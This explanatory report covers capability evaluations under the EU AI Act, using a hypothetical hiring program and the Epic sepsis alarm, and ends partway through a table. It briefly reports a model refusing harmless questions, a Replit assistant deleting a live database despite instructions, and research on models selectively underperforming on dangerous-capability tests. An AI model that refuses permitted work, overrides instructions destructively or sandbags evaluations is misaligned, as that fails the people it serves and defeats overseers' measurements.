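# How capability evaluations support risk management and human oversight under AI regulation

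## What a capability evaluation records and what regulators want it for

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can and cannot do, and how reliably. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, such as reading medical scans or solving programming problems, checks the results against known answers or expert judgement, and records where the system succeeded, where it failed and under which conditions. Developers have long run such tests to compare products, and regulators now want them too. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of certain systems to test them and document the results. Its duties for high-risk systems, meaning those in sensitive areas such as hiring or credit, apply only from December 2027.

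Regulators want to use the record of a capability evaluation to predict harm, help people decide when to rely on a system, and keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. Each use depends on steps outside the test, and those steps can fail even when the test was good.

Providers, deployers and overseers share the work. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system and places it on the market under its own name, and a deployer as an organisation or professional that uses the system under its own authority. If a supermarket chain hires with a program that ranks job applications, the software company that sells the program is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. In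 this example, the overseer would be a recruiter who checks the rankings and can overrule them.

The company has the test results, the supermarket knows who applies for its jobs, and the recruiter sees the application on the screen. The provider's instructions for use are supposed to help them combine this knowledge. According to *Recital 72*, a paragraph in the AI Act's preamble, the aim is for deployers to understand a system's strengths and limitations, choose the right system for their purpose and use it correctly.

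### Capability, propensity, average and reliability

People use "performance" to mean at least four things. Capability is what a system can do when conditions favour success. An amateur pianist who gets through a difficult sonata at home on the fourth attempt has the capability to play it. Propensity is what a system tends to do when left to itself. A colleague may be able to write short emails but still tend to write long ones. Average performance is the share of successes over many attempts. Reliability means succeeding every time, across repetitions and small changes in the task, so a front-door lock that opens on nine turns of the key in ten is unreliable despite its high average.

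In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much capability, average performance and reliability can differ. They gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in groups of four near-copies, and each model answered every question six times. From these answers, they calculated capability as the chance of at least one success in sixteen tries at a group (four tries per question), average performance as the chance of success on a single try, and reliability as the chance of getting all sixteen tries right.

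| Model | At least one of 16 right | Single try right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Judged by what they can do at least once, the two models are practically level. On a single try they are 6.6 points apart, and when every answer has to be right the distance grows to 29.4 points. (A small part of that, 4.4 points, comes from Claude Opus 5.5 refusing harmless questions.)

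None of these columns measures propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as what a system "tends to do", as opposed to what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that may be very good at assigning staff to tasks but still favour one age group. More capability makes success more likely, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. The paper illustrates this with a choice between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). An overcautious system takes the sure $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, though both may be able to calculate the averages.

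Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of language models towards one extreme or the other of a propensity, and found that capability and propensity together predicted the models' behaviour better than either did alone. The gain depends on the task, and they reported it for the tendency to answer without knowing, on question sets where half the questions had no answer in the supplied text.

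### Six cars with the same score

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses an imaginary case to show what an average leaves out. Six AI systems, A to F, drive cars on roads that differ in how winding and how foggy they are, and all six have a success rate of 62.5%. A's failures depend only on how winding the road is, and B's only on fog. Predicting how C and D will do requires knowing both conditions. No simple rule about bends and fog predicts whether E or F will succeed.

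Suppose evaluators send a car like A and a car like E on 800 trips each, 100 for each combination of road and weather, and count the safe arrivals.

| | Straight | Slight bends | Winding | Very winding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A, clear | 98 | 96 | 44 | 12 |
| Car A, fog | 97 | 95 | 45 | 13 |
| Car E, clear | 61 | 65 | 60 | 64 |
| Car E, fog | 64 | 60 | 66 | 60 |

Cars A and E each arrive safely on 500 of 800 trips (62.5%). An owner who has seen this table can keep car A off the two winding kinds of road. On the remaining 400 trips, car A arrives safely 386 times (96.5%). The owner avoids 286 of the car's 300 failures but also gives up 114 trips that would have gone well. The same rule doesn't help the owner of car E, which still arrives safely on only 250 of 400 trips (62.5%). Even picking the four best squares of the table with hindsight raises car E's rate to just 65%.

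The average also depends on the mix of trips in the test. Car A's success rate drops to about 42% in a mountain district where four trips in five are on winding roads, and rises to about 93% in a flat city where only one in twenty is. Car E's rate stays at 62.5% in both places. The single score is therefore close to useless for car A without the table, though it is all there is to know for car E.

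Straight and gently bending roads are car A's operating conditions, the surroundings in which users can expect its tested performance to hold. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar idea, the "validity envelope", and argues that a system that fails often can still be useful if people can tell in advance where its envelope ends. Some evidence comes from an experiment the paper describes, in which a small predictor screened data-formatting tasks before they went to versions of GPT-3, an early language model. Rejecting the tasks it gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

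This only works if the owner can see the condition before setting out and the evaluator recorded the right condition. Car E may fail whenever the sun is low, but a table that records only bends and fog would not show that. A car that crashes on every trip is predictable, so predictability alone is also of little use.

Real systems seem to fall somewhere between A and E. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 91.2% of single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have produced a perfect run of sixteen only about 23% of the time (0.912^16). It did so 63% of the time, so its errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

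The clusters are small, which limits their use for documenting a model's weak points. For the twelve best models, most groups with any failure had only one question that the model got wrong, and it answered the three near-copies correctly every time. An evaluator can accurately report that a model is weak at reading images, where 73% of the wrong answers arose, but a user still won't know which images the model will misread.

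### Where test results enter a risk estimate

The European Commission's text of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Test results provide evidence about both, but are not enough to determine either.

The test gives car A a failure rate of 3.5% on the easier roads and 71.5% on the winding ones. To estimate the probability of harm, one also needs to know how often the car will meet each kind of road and how often a failure hurts somebody. If one failure in a hundred does, the same car can be expected to cause harm on about 7 trips in 10,000 in the flat city and about 58 in 10,000 in the mountain district. The provider may not know which of the two places the buyer has in mind. *Recital 93*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition, states that deployers are best placed to understand how a high-risk system will actually be used and can spot risks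 that nobody foresaw during development.

Evaluators can account for severity only if they record what kind of failure occurred, as well as whether one did. A car that stops at the roadside and a car that leaves the road both fail to arrive, but the second failure is more severe. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates the risk of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits minor violations on 8% of tasks therefore has the same risk, 0.02, as one that commits serious violations on 2%, though few organisations would consider them equivalent. The paper leaves this figure out of its overall reliability score because averaging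 can hide a rare catastrophe. The Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, but does not require multiplying them.

### Predicting risk

To predict risk, a provider uses a test result to estimate how often the system will fail in use, then uses that estimate to choose a protective measure, such as a redesign, a warning or a limit on where customers may run the system. Under the European Commission's text of *Recital 65*, providers should consider the intended purpose, reasonably foreseeable misuse and the system's interaction with its environment. Foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour, such as driving car A into the mountains because the journey is shorter.

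The step from test to use is weak because it assumes that the inputs, users and surroundings will resemble those of the test and continue to do so. Rabanser and colleagues point out that organisations move their databases and change their data formats after an evaluation, and that an agent's reliability can decline without anyone noticing. Even without such changes, many of the 15 models they tested were sensitive to harmless rewording of an instruction. They also cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A provider that runs the test carefully will still choose the wrong protective measure if the estimate is wrong.

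### Deciding when to rely on a system

For human oversight, the provider documents a limit so that the overseer can understand it and better decide when to follow the system and when to overrule it. This assumes that knowing about a limit changes what people do. A recruiter who has read that the ranking program misjudges applicants with career breaks still has to notice the break in the ninetieth application of the afternoon, remember the warning and overrule the ranking.

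*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites research in which older language models failed more often on tasks that people rated as difficult, but people made poor use of their sense of difficulty to predict those errors. With current models, that sense may mislead them. Kelly and colleagues found that people did best on questions about images, where the models did worst, and struggled most with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). The researchers had picked questions that made models fail, so the reversal may be weaker in ordinary work. To the extent that it holds, an overseer cannot rely on what feels hard to predict errors and depends more on the written record.

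This step matters more for some jobs than for others. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, as long as somebody reviews its work before it takes effect. Without that review, the same agent may be unacceptable. This argument depends on the reviewer catching the errors.

### Preventing misuse

In the third chain, evaluators measure a dangerous ability, and a high result leads the provider to add a safeguard or restrict access. This chain mainly concerns general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The dangerous abilities include helping with chemical or biological weapons and with cyberattacks, both of which appear in the European Commission's text of *Recital 110*. The AI Act's *Recital 111* states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Providers of such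 models therefore have to evaluate them before release. *Recital 114*, in Mishcon de Reya's edition, includes adversarial testing in this requirement, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

The average success rate is the wrong measure of misuse risk because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works, whereas a hospital needs its software to work every time. If a model succeeds at a harmful task on one try in ten, and the tries are independent, sixteen tries produce at least one success about 81% of the time. This calculation overstates the danger for some tasks, because the attacker must still recognise the answer that works and, with explosives, may not survive a failed attempt. It applies better to computer break-ins, where success is obvious and failure may do the attacker little harm.

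Measurement is the step most likely to fail, particularly the interpretation of a low score. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, stress that a test can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A model may score low because the evaluators gave it too few tools, phrased the tasks badly, or stopped too soon. Their effort to bring out a model's best work is called elicitation, and when it is weak, a low score may understate what the model can do. Grey and Segerie also report that researchers have got language models to underperform selectively on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on general tests. A provider that mistakes a low score for a missing ability will leave out the safeguard, and may discover the mistake only when someone tries harder than the evaluators did and elicits the ability.

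## The EU rules for high-risk systems, from test results to instructions for use

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk because of either its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, such as hiring, and Annex I lists the relevant product laws, such as the one on medical devices. Separate rules cover general-purpose models. Five articles govern what providers and deployers of high-risk systems do with test results. Article 9 covers testing and risk management, Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness, Article 13 covers the instructions for use, Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 26 covers the duties of deployers.

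A hypothetical example with invented figures shows how they fit together. Suppose the software company that supplies the supermarket chain has built a program that reads applications for shop jobs and recommends an interview or a rejection.

### Setting limits before the test

Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before they sell it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit its intended purpose. Defining these in advance keeps a company from looking at the results and then picking the measure that makes its program look best. The software company commits to an overall accuracy of at least 90% and a rejection rate of no more than 12% among suitable applicants in any group.

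It then runs the program on 10,000 old applications that experienced recruiters have sorted into suitable and unsuitable. One applicant in ten had spent a year or more out of work.

| Applicants | Suitable, program recommends interview | Suitable, program recommends rejection | Unsuitable, program recommends rejection | Unsuitable, program recommends interview | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
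| Continuous work history (9,000) | 3,312 | 288 | 5,130 | 270 | 93.8% |
| Career break (1,000) | 240 | 160 | 570 | 30 | 81.0% |
| All (10,000) | 3,552 | 448 | 5,700 | 300 | 92.5% |

The program passes the accuracy test but fails the test for career breaks. It recommends rejecting 8% of suitable applicants with continuous work histories (288 of 3,600) but 40% of those with a break (160 of 400). This hardly affects the overall accuracy score because the group with breaks is small. The program's 81% accuracy within that group also understates the problem, since most of the group is unsuitable and the program correctly rejects most unsuitable applicants. A program that rejected everyone with a career break would still be 60% accurate for the group.

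The test can also miss errors because it compares the program's verdicts with the recruiters' earlier ones. If those recruiters marked people down for gaps in their CVs, then when the program repeats their mistake, the test counts it as a correct answer. The true error rate for people with career breaks could therefore be higher than 40%.

The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", but the term can sensibly be read as a limit on an error rate, together with how sure the provider must be that the true rate is below it. That certainty depends partly on the size of each group. With 400 suitable career-break applicants, the 40% figure is accurate to within about 5 percentage points either way. With only 20, the margin would be about 21 points, and the company could conclude very little about the true rate.

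The company also has to think of testing for career breaks. Article 9 requires providers to identify "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" and to consider people under 18 and other vulnerable groups, but it doesn't list which groups to test. The law also makes some groups hard to test. To find out whether the program is harsher on people whose break was due to illness, the company needs health data, which EU data protection law restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, allows providers to use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would do. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The 2024 Act already gave providers of high-risk systems this permission. The amendment extends it to deployers, so the supermarket chain could run its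 own check, though it isn't required to.

Article 15 adds that a high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life and withstand errors and manipulation. For example, applicants might hide keywords in white text to fool the program. The company might also retrain it every year on the people the chain hired. If the program rejects most applicants with career breaks, few of them will appear among next year's examples of successful staff, and the program may learn to reject even more of them. Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must eliminate such feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible.

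### From an error rate to a protective measure

The chain receives 20,000 applications a year. If they resemble those in the test, 2,000 applicants have a career break, 800 of them are suitable, and the program recommends rejecting 320 of those 800. At the error rate for everyone else, it would recommend rejecting 64. The weakness therefore denies about 256 suitable people a year an interview at this employer. The Act covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and this pattern may amount to discrimination because many people with career breaks have been raising children or recovering from illness.

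Under Article 9, providers test high-risk systems to find the right protective measures. They must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control the risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk ("residual risk" in the Act) must then be acceptable.

The company starts with the design. Its engineers find that the program relies heavily on how recently an applicant last worked, and they retrain it without that information. On a fresh set of 10,000 applications with the same make-up, the program wrongly rejects 60 of the 400 suitable career-break applicants (15%), down from 160 (40%). The other results stay the same, so overall accuracy rises only from 92.5% to 93.5%.

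That still exceeds the company's limit of 12%, so the company adds a control. The program will mark every application in which it detects a long gap, and a recruiter must read each marked application before the employer rejects the applicant. The program misses one long gap in ten because some applicants leave out dates. Per 1,000 career-break applicants, it recommends 630 rejections (60 wrong and 570 right) and marks 567 of them, including 54 of the wrong ones. The recruiter therefore has to find the mistakes among the marked rejections, about one in ten.

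Whether the company meets its limit now depends on how many of the 54 the recruiter finds. It needs the recruiter to find at least 12 (22%). If the recruiter finds half, 33 of the 400 suitable applicants stay rejected (8.3%). If the recruiter finds none, the rate stays at 15%. To call the residual risk acceptable, the company therefore has to make an assumption about how many a recruiter who works for someone else will find.

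### The instructions for use

The company passes on what it has learned through the instructions for use, whose minimum content Article 13 lists. Point 3(b) covers the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations. Applied to the hiring program, the main entries could look like this:

| Required content | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Recommending applicants for shop jobs. We have not tested the program on managers or office staff. |
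| Accuracy, the metrics behind it, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it | 93.5% agreement with experienced recruiters. Expect less if many of your applicants have career breaks. |
| Circumstances that may lead to risks, including foreseeable misuse | Do not reject marked applications automatically. |
| Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | The program wrongly rejects 15% of suitable applicants with a career break of a year or more, against 8% of others. |
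| Specifications for input data, "when appropriate" | Ask applicants for the dates of each job. Without dates, the program may miss a gap. |
| Information for interpreting the output, "where applicable" | A recommendation to reject is not a finding that the applicant is unqualified. |

The recruiter needs the fourth entry most, but it is one of the entries that the Act requires only "when appropriate". A company reluctant to publish the 15% figure could argue that including it is not appropriate. The duties to report circumstances that affect accuracy or threaten fundamental rights have no such qualifier, so a provider that has found the weakness would struggle to justify omitting career breaks altogether. A vague warning without an error rate might still be enough to comply. A provider that never tested for career breaks has no rate to report. It must still disclose foreseeable circumstances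 as well as known ones, but a warning such as "results may vary for unusual careers" would not help a recruiter much.

Article 13 also requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", but it is hard to be both concise and complete. A table of error rates for forty groups would be complete, but few recruiters would read it. Mishcon de Reya's edition of *Recital 74* urges providers to describe performance without misleading statements. By that standard, "93.5% accurate" on its own would be a poor entry even though it is true, because an employer that recruits mainly parents returning to work would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

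AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, has published a transparency guide with advice on filling in these entries. The guide recommends building the accuracy metrics into the software so that the instructions match each new version (AESIA, 2025). Such metrics could also show when changes in the incoming data have made a published figure wrong. The guide also advises providers to choose the simplest model that reaches the accuracy they need.

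### What the recruiter must be able to do

Article 14 describes human oversight as a way to prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. For the hiring program, these are the 54 marked mistakes. Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong
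- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

The recruiter has to know that the program is weak on career breaks, see the mark on the screen, and be able to invite the applicant anyway. If the program starts rejecting every applicant from one town, the recruiter should notice and be able to go back to reading applications without it.

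The article requires providers to enable these things but does not specify what share of errors an overseer has to catch, so it is unclear how a provider could show that it has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that standards to guide compliance tests are still in development.

In another of the Spanish guides, AESIA (2025) proposes a practical test called a "forced error" mode. The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to check whether its staff notice them. The guide's example is an insulin pump that proposes an unsuitable dose, which the doctor has to recognise and correct. In the hiring case, the chain could hide 20 wrong rejections among 200 marked applications. If the recruiter corrects 9 of them (45%), the same rate in real use would leave 9% of suitable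 career-break applicants rejected, which is within the company's limit.

Such a test would be clearly better than a signed statement that the recruiter has read the instructions. But with only 20 cases, the recruiter's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 67%, and the lower end is only just above the break-even point of 22%. AESIA also restricts forced errors to test environments, because they could cause real errors in live use. Recruiters may be more alert during a test than in their normal work, so the result is probably somewhat too high.

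The agency recommends more human checking than the company does. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many, and it advises against reviewing decisions only after they have taken effect. At four minutes per application, reading the chain's 1,134 marked rejections takes about 76 hours a year. Reading all 20,000 applications takes 1,333 hours, and the chain presumably bought the program to avoid that work.

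Under the cheaper plan, however, no recruiter looks again at the applications of suitable people with continuous work histories whom the program rejects. At this chain there are 576 of them a year, against 120 with career breaks, because more applicants have continuous histories.

### What the supermarket chain must do

Article 26 requires the chain to take appropriate measures to use the program according to its instructions. The chain must appoint a competent overseer, give that person the necessary support, and make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also keep the program's automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk AI system is used in the decision.

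The European Parliament and Council still require competence, but their amending regulation has relaxed a related requirement. Providers and deployers now only have to support their staff's general knowledge of AI, and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system. This would be fairly easy if the logs recorded both the program's recommendation and the person's final decision, as AESIA recommends. Suppose that after six months the chain finds that its recruiter has read 567 marked rejections and reversed three, while the test results suggest that about 54 were wrong. The program may have become much better, but it is more likely that the recruiter has begun accepting its recommendations without properly checking them.

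If the chain, as the deployer, has reason to think that the program may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

### The reasons given in the preamble

The Act's articles create duties, while its recitals explain the purpose of those duties but are not binding by themselves. *Recital 66*, in the European Commission's text, gives the most general justification for the requirements. It states, without offering evidence, that they are "necessary to effectively mitigate the risks" and that no less trade-restrictive measure is reasonably available.

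Other recitals give more specific arguments, each of which goes further than the corresponding duty. Under the European Commission's text of Recital 65, providers should describe risky circumstances in the instructions so that the deployer "is aware and takes them into account". Article 13 requires the provider to write the warning, and Article 26 requires the deployer to take appropriate measures to follow the instructions. Neither article ensures that the recruiter remembers the warning when those circumstances arise.

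Under Recital 72 of the AI Act, the instructions should help deployers choose the right system, so the chain needs to read them before it buys. Article 13 requires only that they accompany the system, so a careful buyer should ask for them during negotiations. The recital also suggests illustrative examples of a system's limitations, which the article does not require. A recruiter would probably learn more from a sample application that the program wrongly rejected than from the 15% figure.

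*Recital 73* (as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls for overseers to receive guidance on "if, when and how to intervene". This is more demanding than Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to override the system but not that they be prompted at the right moment. The company's mark on applications with a gap follows the recital. A sentence on page 30 of a manual might satisfy Article 14 but not the recital.

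### No number for acceptable risk

The company chose its own limit of 12%. If it had chosen 45%, the original program would have passed, even though it turned away 40% of suitable career-break applicants. Fixing a threshold before the test prevents a company from moving it afterwards, but not from choosing a lax one. Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify what level is acceptable or who decides. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure.

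One reason is that the law covers so many kinds of system. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from a think tank in Brussels, identifies the range of techniques and uses as a central difficulty in applying the Act. Any single limit on error rates would be wrong for most systems, because a rate that an employer might tolerate in a first sift of job applications would be intolerable in an insulin pump.

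The European standard on risk management does not fill this gap for particular uses. According to iTeh Standards' summary of *AI Risk Management*, the standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The software company would have to write down why it chose 12%, which is useful to an inspector, but the inspector could not use the standard to determine whether 12% is too high.

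*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for making the requirements stricter or looser according to how severe and how uncertain the risks are. Another yardstick is the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which Mishcon de Reya's text of Recital 74 mentions. If competing programs wrongly reject 9% of suitable applicants who have taken career breaks, the company will find it hard to defend a rate of 15% for its own program. But this comparison requires measuring the competitors in the same way, and common measurements are scarce. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods but sets no deadline.

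At first, the company would assess its own hiring program. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, according to the European Parliament and Council. An authority might examine the program later, for instance after a complaint, and disagree with the 12% limit the company set.

### Accurate on average, arbitrary for the individual

Even a demanding limit applies to groups of applicants, not to each individual rejection. Suppose the company trains the final program twice on the same applications, from different random starting points, and both versions are 93.5% accurate. If each version shares half of its mistakes with the other, the two disagree about 6.5% of applicants, or 1,300 of the chain's 20,000 a year. For those people, the recommendation depends on which version the company happened to ship, although the accuracy figure in the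 instructions would be the same for either.

The Act only partly addresses this case. Articles 9 and 15 require consistent performance, which could be read strictly to cover it, but neither defines "consistent". Article 13 requires providers to describe, where applicable, what explanations the system can offer. AESIA's transparency guide recommends showing under what circumstances the result would have been different. That could help a rejected applicant contest the decision, but it would not make the decision less arbitrary, since the other version might have an equally clear explanation for inviting the same person.

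A more direct remedy is to train several versions and send a recruiter the applications on which they disagree. With two versions, that means 1,300 applications and about 87 hours of review a year at this chain. The five articles do not expressly require this. It would also miss mistakes that both versions make, including any they learned by copying recruiters' verdicts.

### Who carries the remaining risk

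Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions that providers write. A provider could use this to make its own unfinished work the customer's duty. If the software company had skipped the redesign, left the error rate at 40%, and simply told employers to check marked applications, the program would wrongly reject 160 of 400 suitable career-break applicants and mark 144 of those 160. To bring the rate down to 12%, the recruiter would have to reverse 112 of the 144 marked rejections, or 78%, compared with 22% after the redesign.

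The order in which a provider takes its measures therefore matters a great deal to the overseer. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, Article 9 sets no priority among measures, but the risk-management standard, EN 18228, does. The standard puts safe design first, then protective measures, with information and training for users only as a last resort. The wording of Article 9 seems to support the same order, since it requires providers to reduce risks by design "in as far as technically feasible" and reserves controls for risks they cannot eliminate. Under either reading, a company that knew how to retrain the program but chose a warning instead would find that choice hard to defend.

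Article 9 also requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer. An instruction that only a statistician could follow, for example, would do little to reduce risk when the deployer is a supermarket. If the residual risk is still unacceptable after all the measures, including any warnings, the provider may not put the system on the market, as VDE notes.

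It is reasonable to shift some responsibility to deployers. One reason for placing duties on them, according to *Recital 91* in Mishcon de Reya's edition, is the need to monitor performance in real-life settings, and only the chain can see whether its recruiter has stopped reading. The provider is still the only party that can retrain the program. The difficult cases will be redesigns that are technically feasible but expensive, because Article 9 mentions feasibility but not cost.

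### Standards, guidance and dates

Providers can choose how to meet the Act's requirements, but following a harmonised standard is safer. European standards bodies write these standards, and once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching requirements. The standard on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) was still a draft when AESIA issued its guides in December 2025. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council cited the delay in standards as one of the reasons for postponing the duties.

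The sixteen Spanish guides are a stopgap and are not legally binding. They grew out of a trial in which AESIA and other authorities advised Spanish companies on twelve high-risk systems. According to AESIA, a European Commission working group is to use them as a basis for European guides. The Spanish guides are dated 10 December 2025 and describe the Act as it stood before the 2026 amendments. AESIA promised to update them once those amendments passed.

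*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* sets new dates for the high-risk requirements. For systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems that are high-risk because of a product law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council also want the Commission to have guidance and other support ready in time, including advice due by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor systems after sale.

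Systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. One lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same model. If the software company sells its original program to one employer in November 2027, it can keep selling that version with its 40% error rate for career breaks and without the instructions that Article 13 requires, though discrimination law would still apply. Retraining the program to reduce those errors could count as a significant change, and the company would then have to comply with the Act in full.

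## A hospital sepsis alarm that was less accurate in use than its maker stated

The EU will require providers of high-risk AI systems to state the accuracy that deployers can expect. Hundreds of American hospitals have already used software whose maker reported such a figure. The software warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. When researchers at one hospital tested it on their own patients, it was much less accurate than its maker had reported.

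Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs are ambiguous. Under an older screening checklist, a patient could count as a possible sepsis case just because she was in labour, according to Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021).

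Epic Systems makes software that many hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, a formula that weighs items in a patient's record and produces a score from 0 to 100. The model recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and the software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6.

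Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. By Epic's figures, then, the model ranks roughly four in five such pairs correctly. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

The curve plots cases caught against false alarms at every possible threshold. Because the figure covers all thresholds at once, a hospital can't learn from it how often the alarm will sound at a threshold of 6, or how often those alarms will be correct.

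### The test at Michigan Medicine

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adult patients during 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.63.

At the hospital's threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Scaled down to 1,000 stays, with slight rounding, the results look like this:

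| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Four common measures come from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the alarm catches: 22 of 66, or 33%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom the alarm stays silent: 775 of 934, or 83%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct: 22 of 181, or 12%.
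- Negative predictive value is the share of silences that are correct: 775 of 819, or 95%.

Ward staff mostly notice the positive predictive value. They have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and after a few dozen false alarms they may stop checking carefully. The 95% negative predictive value adds little, because 93% of all patients don't have sepsis. As with the hiring program, overall accuracy is a poor guide, because an alarm that never sounded would be 93% accurate, compared with 80% for this one.

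The benefit was smaller than the 22 correct alerts suggest, because doctors gave most of these patients antibiotics in good time. Wong, Otles and colleagues found only 183 stays in which the model flagged a patient with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics, which is about 5 in every 1,000 stays and one for every 38 alerts.

Epic disputed the test in a statement in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It said the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also argued that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid-response team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one.

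A higher threshold would cut false alarms, but it could not catch more cases, and the alarm was already missing two in three. It also could not improve the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The point about tuning is stronger, since a model that hospitals have adjusted to their own patients may rank those patients by risk more accurately.

### Why the stated figure did not carry over

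Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing records, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It had also set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of the US health authorities.

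Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. Both figures can therefore be correct. Epic's figure described how well the model recognises patients whom clinicians also recognise, but hospitals buy an alarm mainly to catch the patients their clinicians would miss.

The model made this problem worse by using antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. At 10:15 the order raises the patient's score above the alert threshold. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who compares the alert with the formal criteria will count it as a correct warning given 45 minutes in advance, although the doctor learned nothing from it.

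Kamran and colleagues measured how much this matters by calculating the original model's accuracy three times on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, each time using only scores from before a different cut-off. The third cut-off was the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct |
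|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
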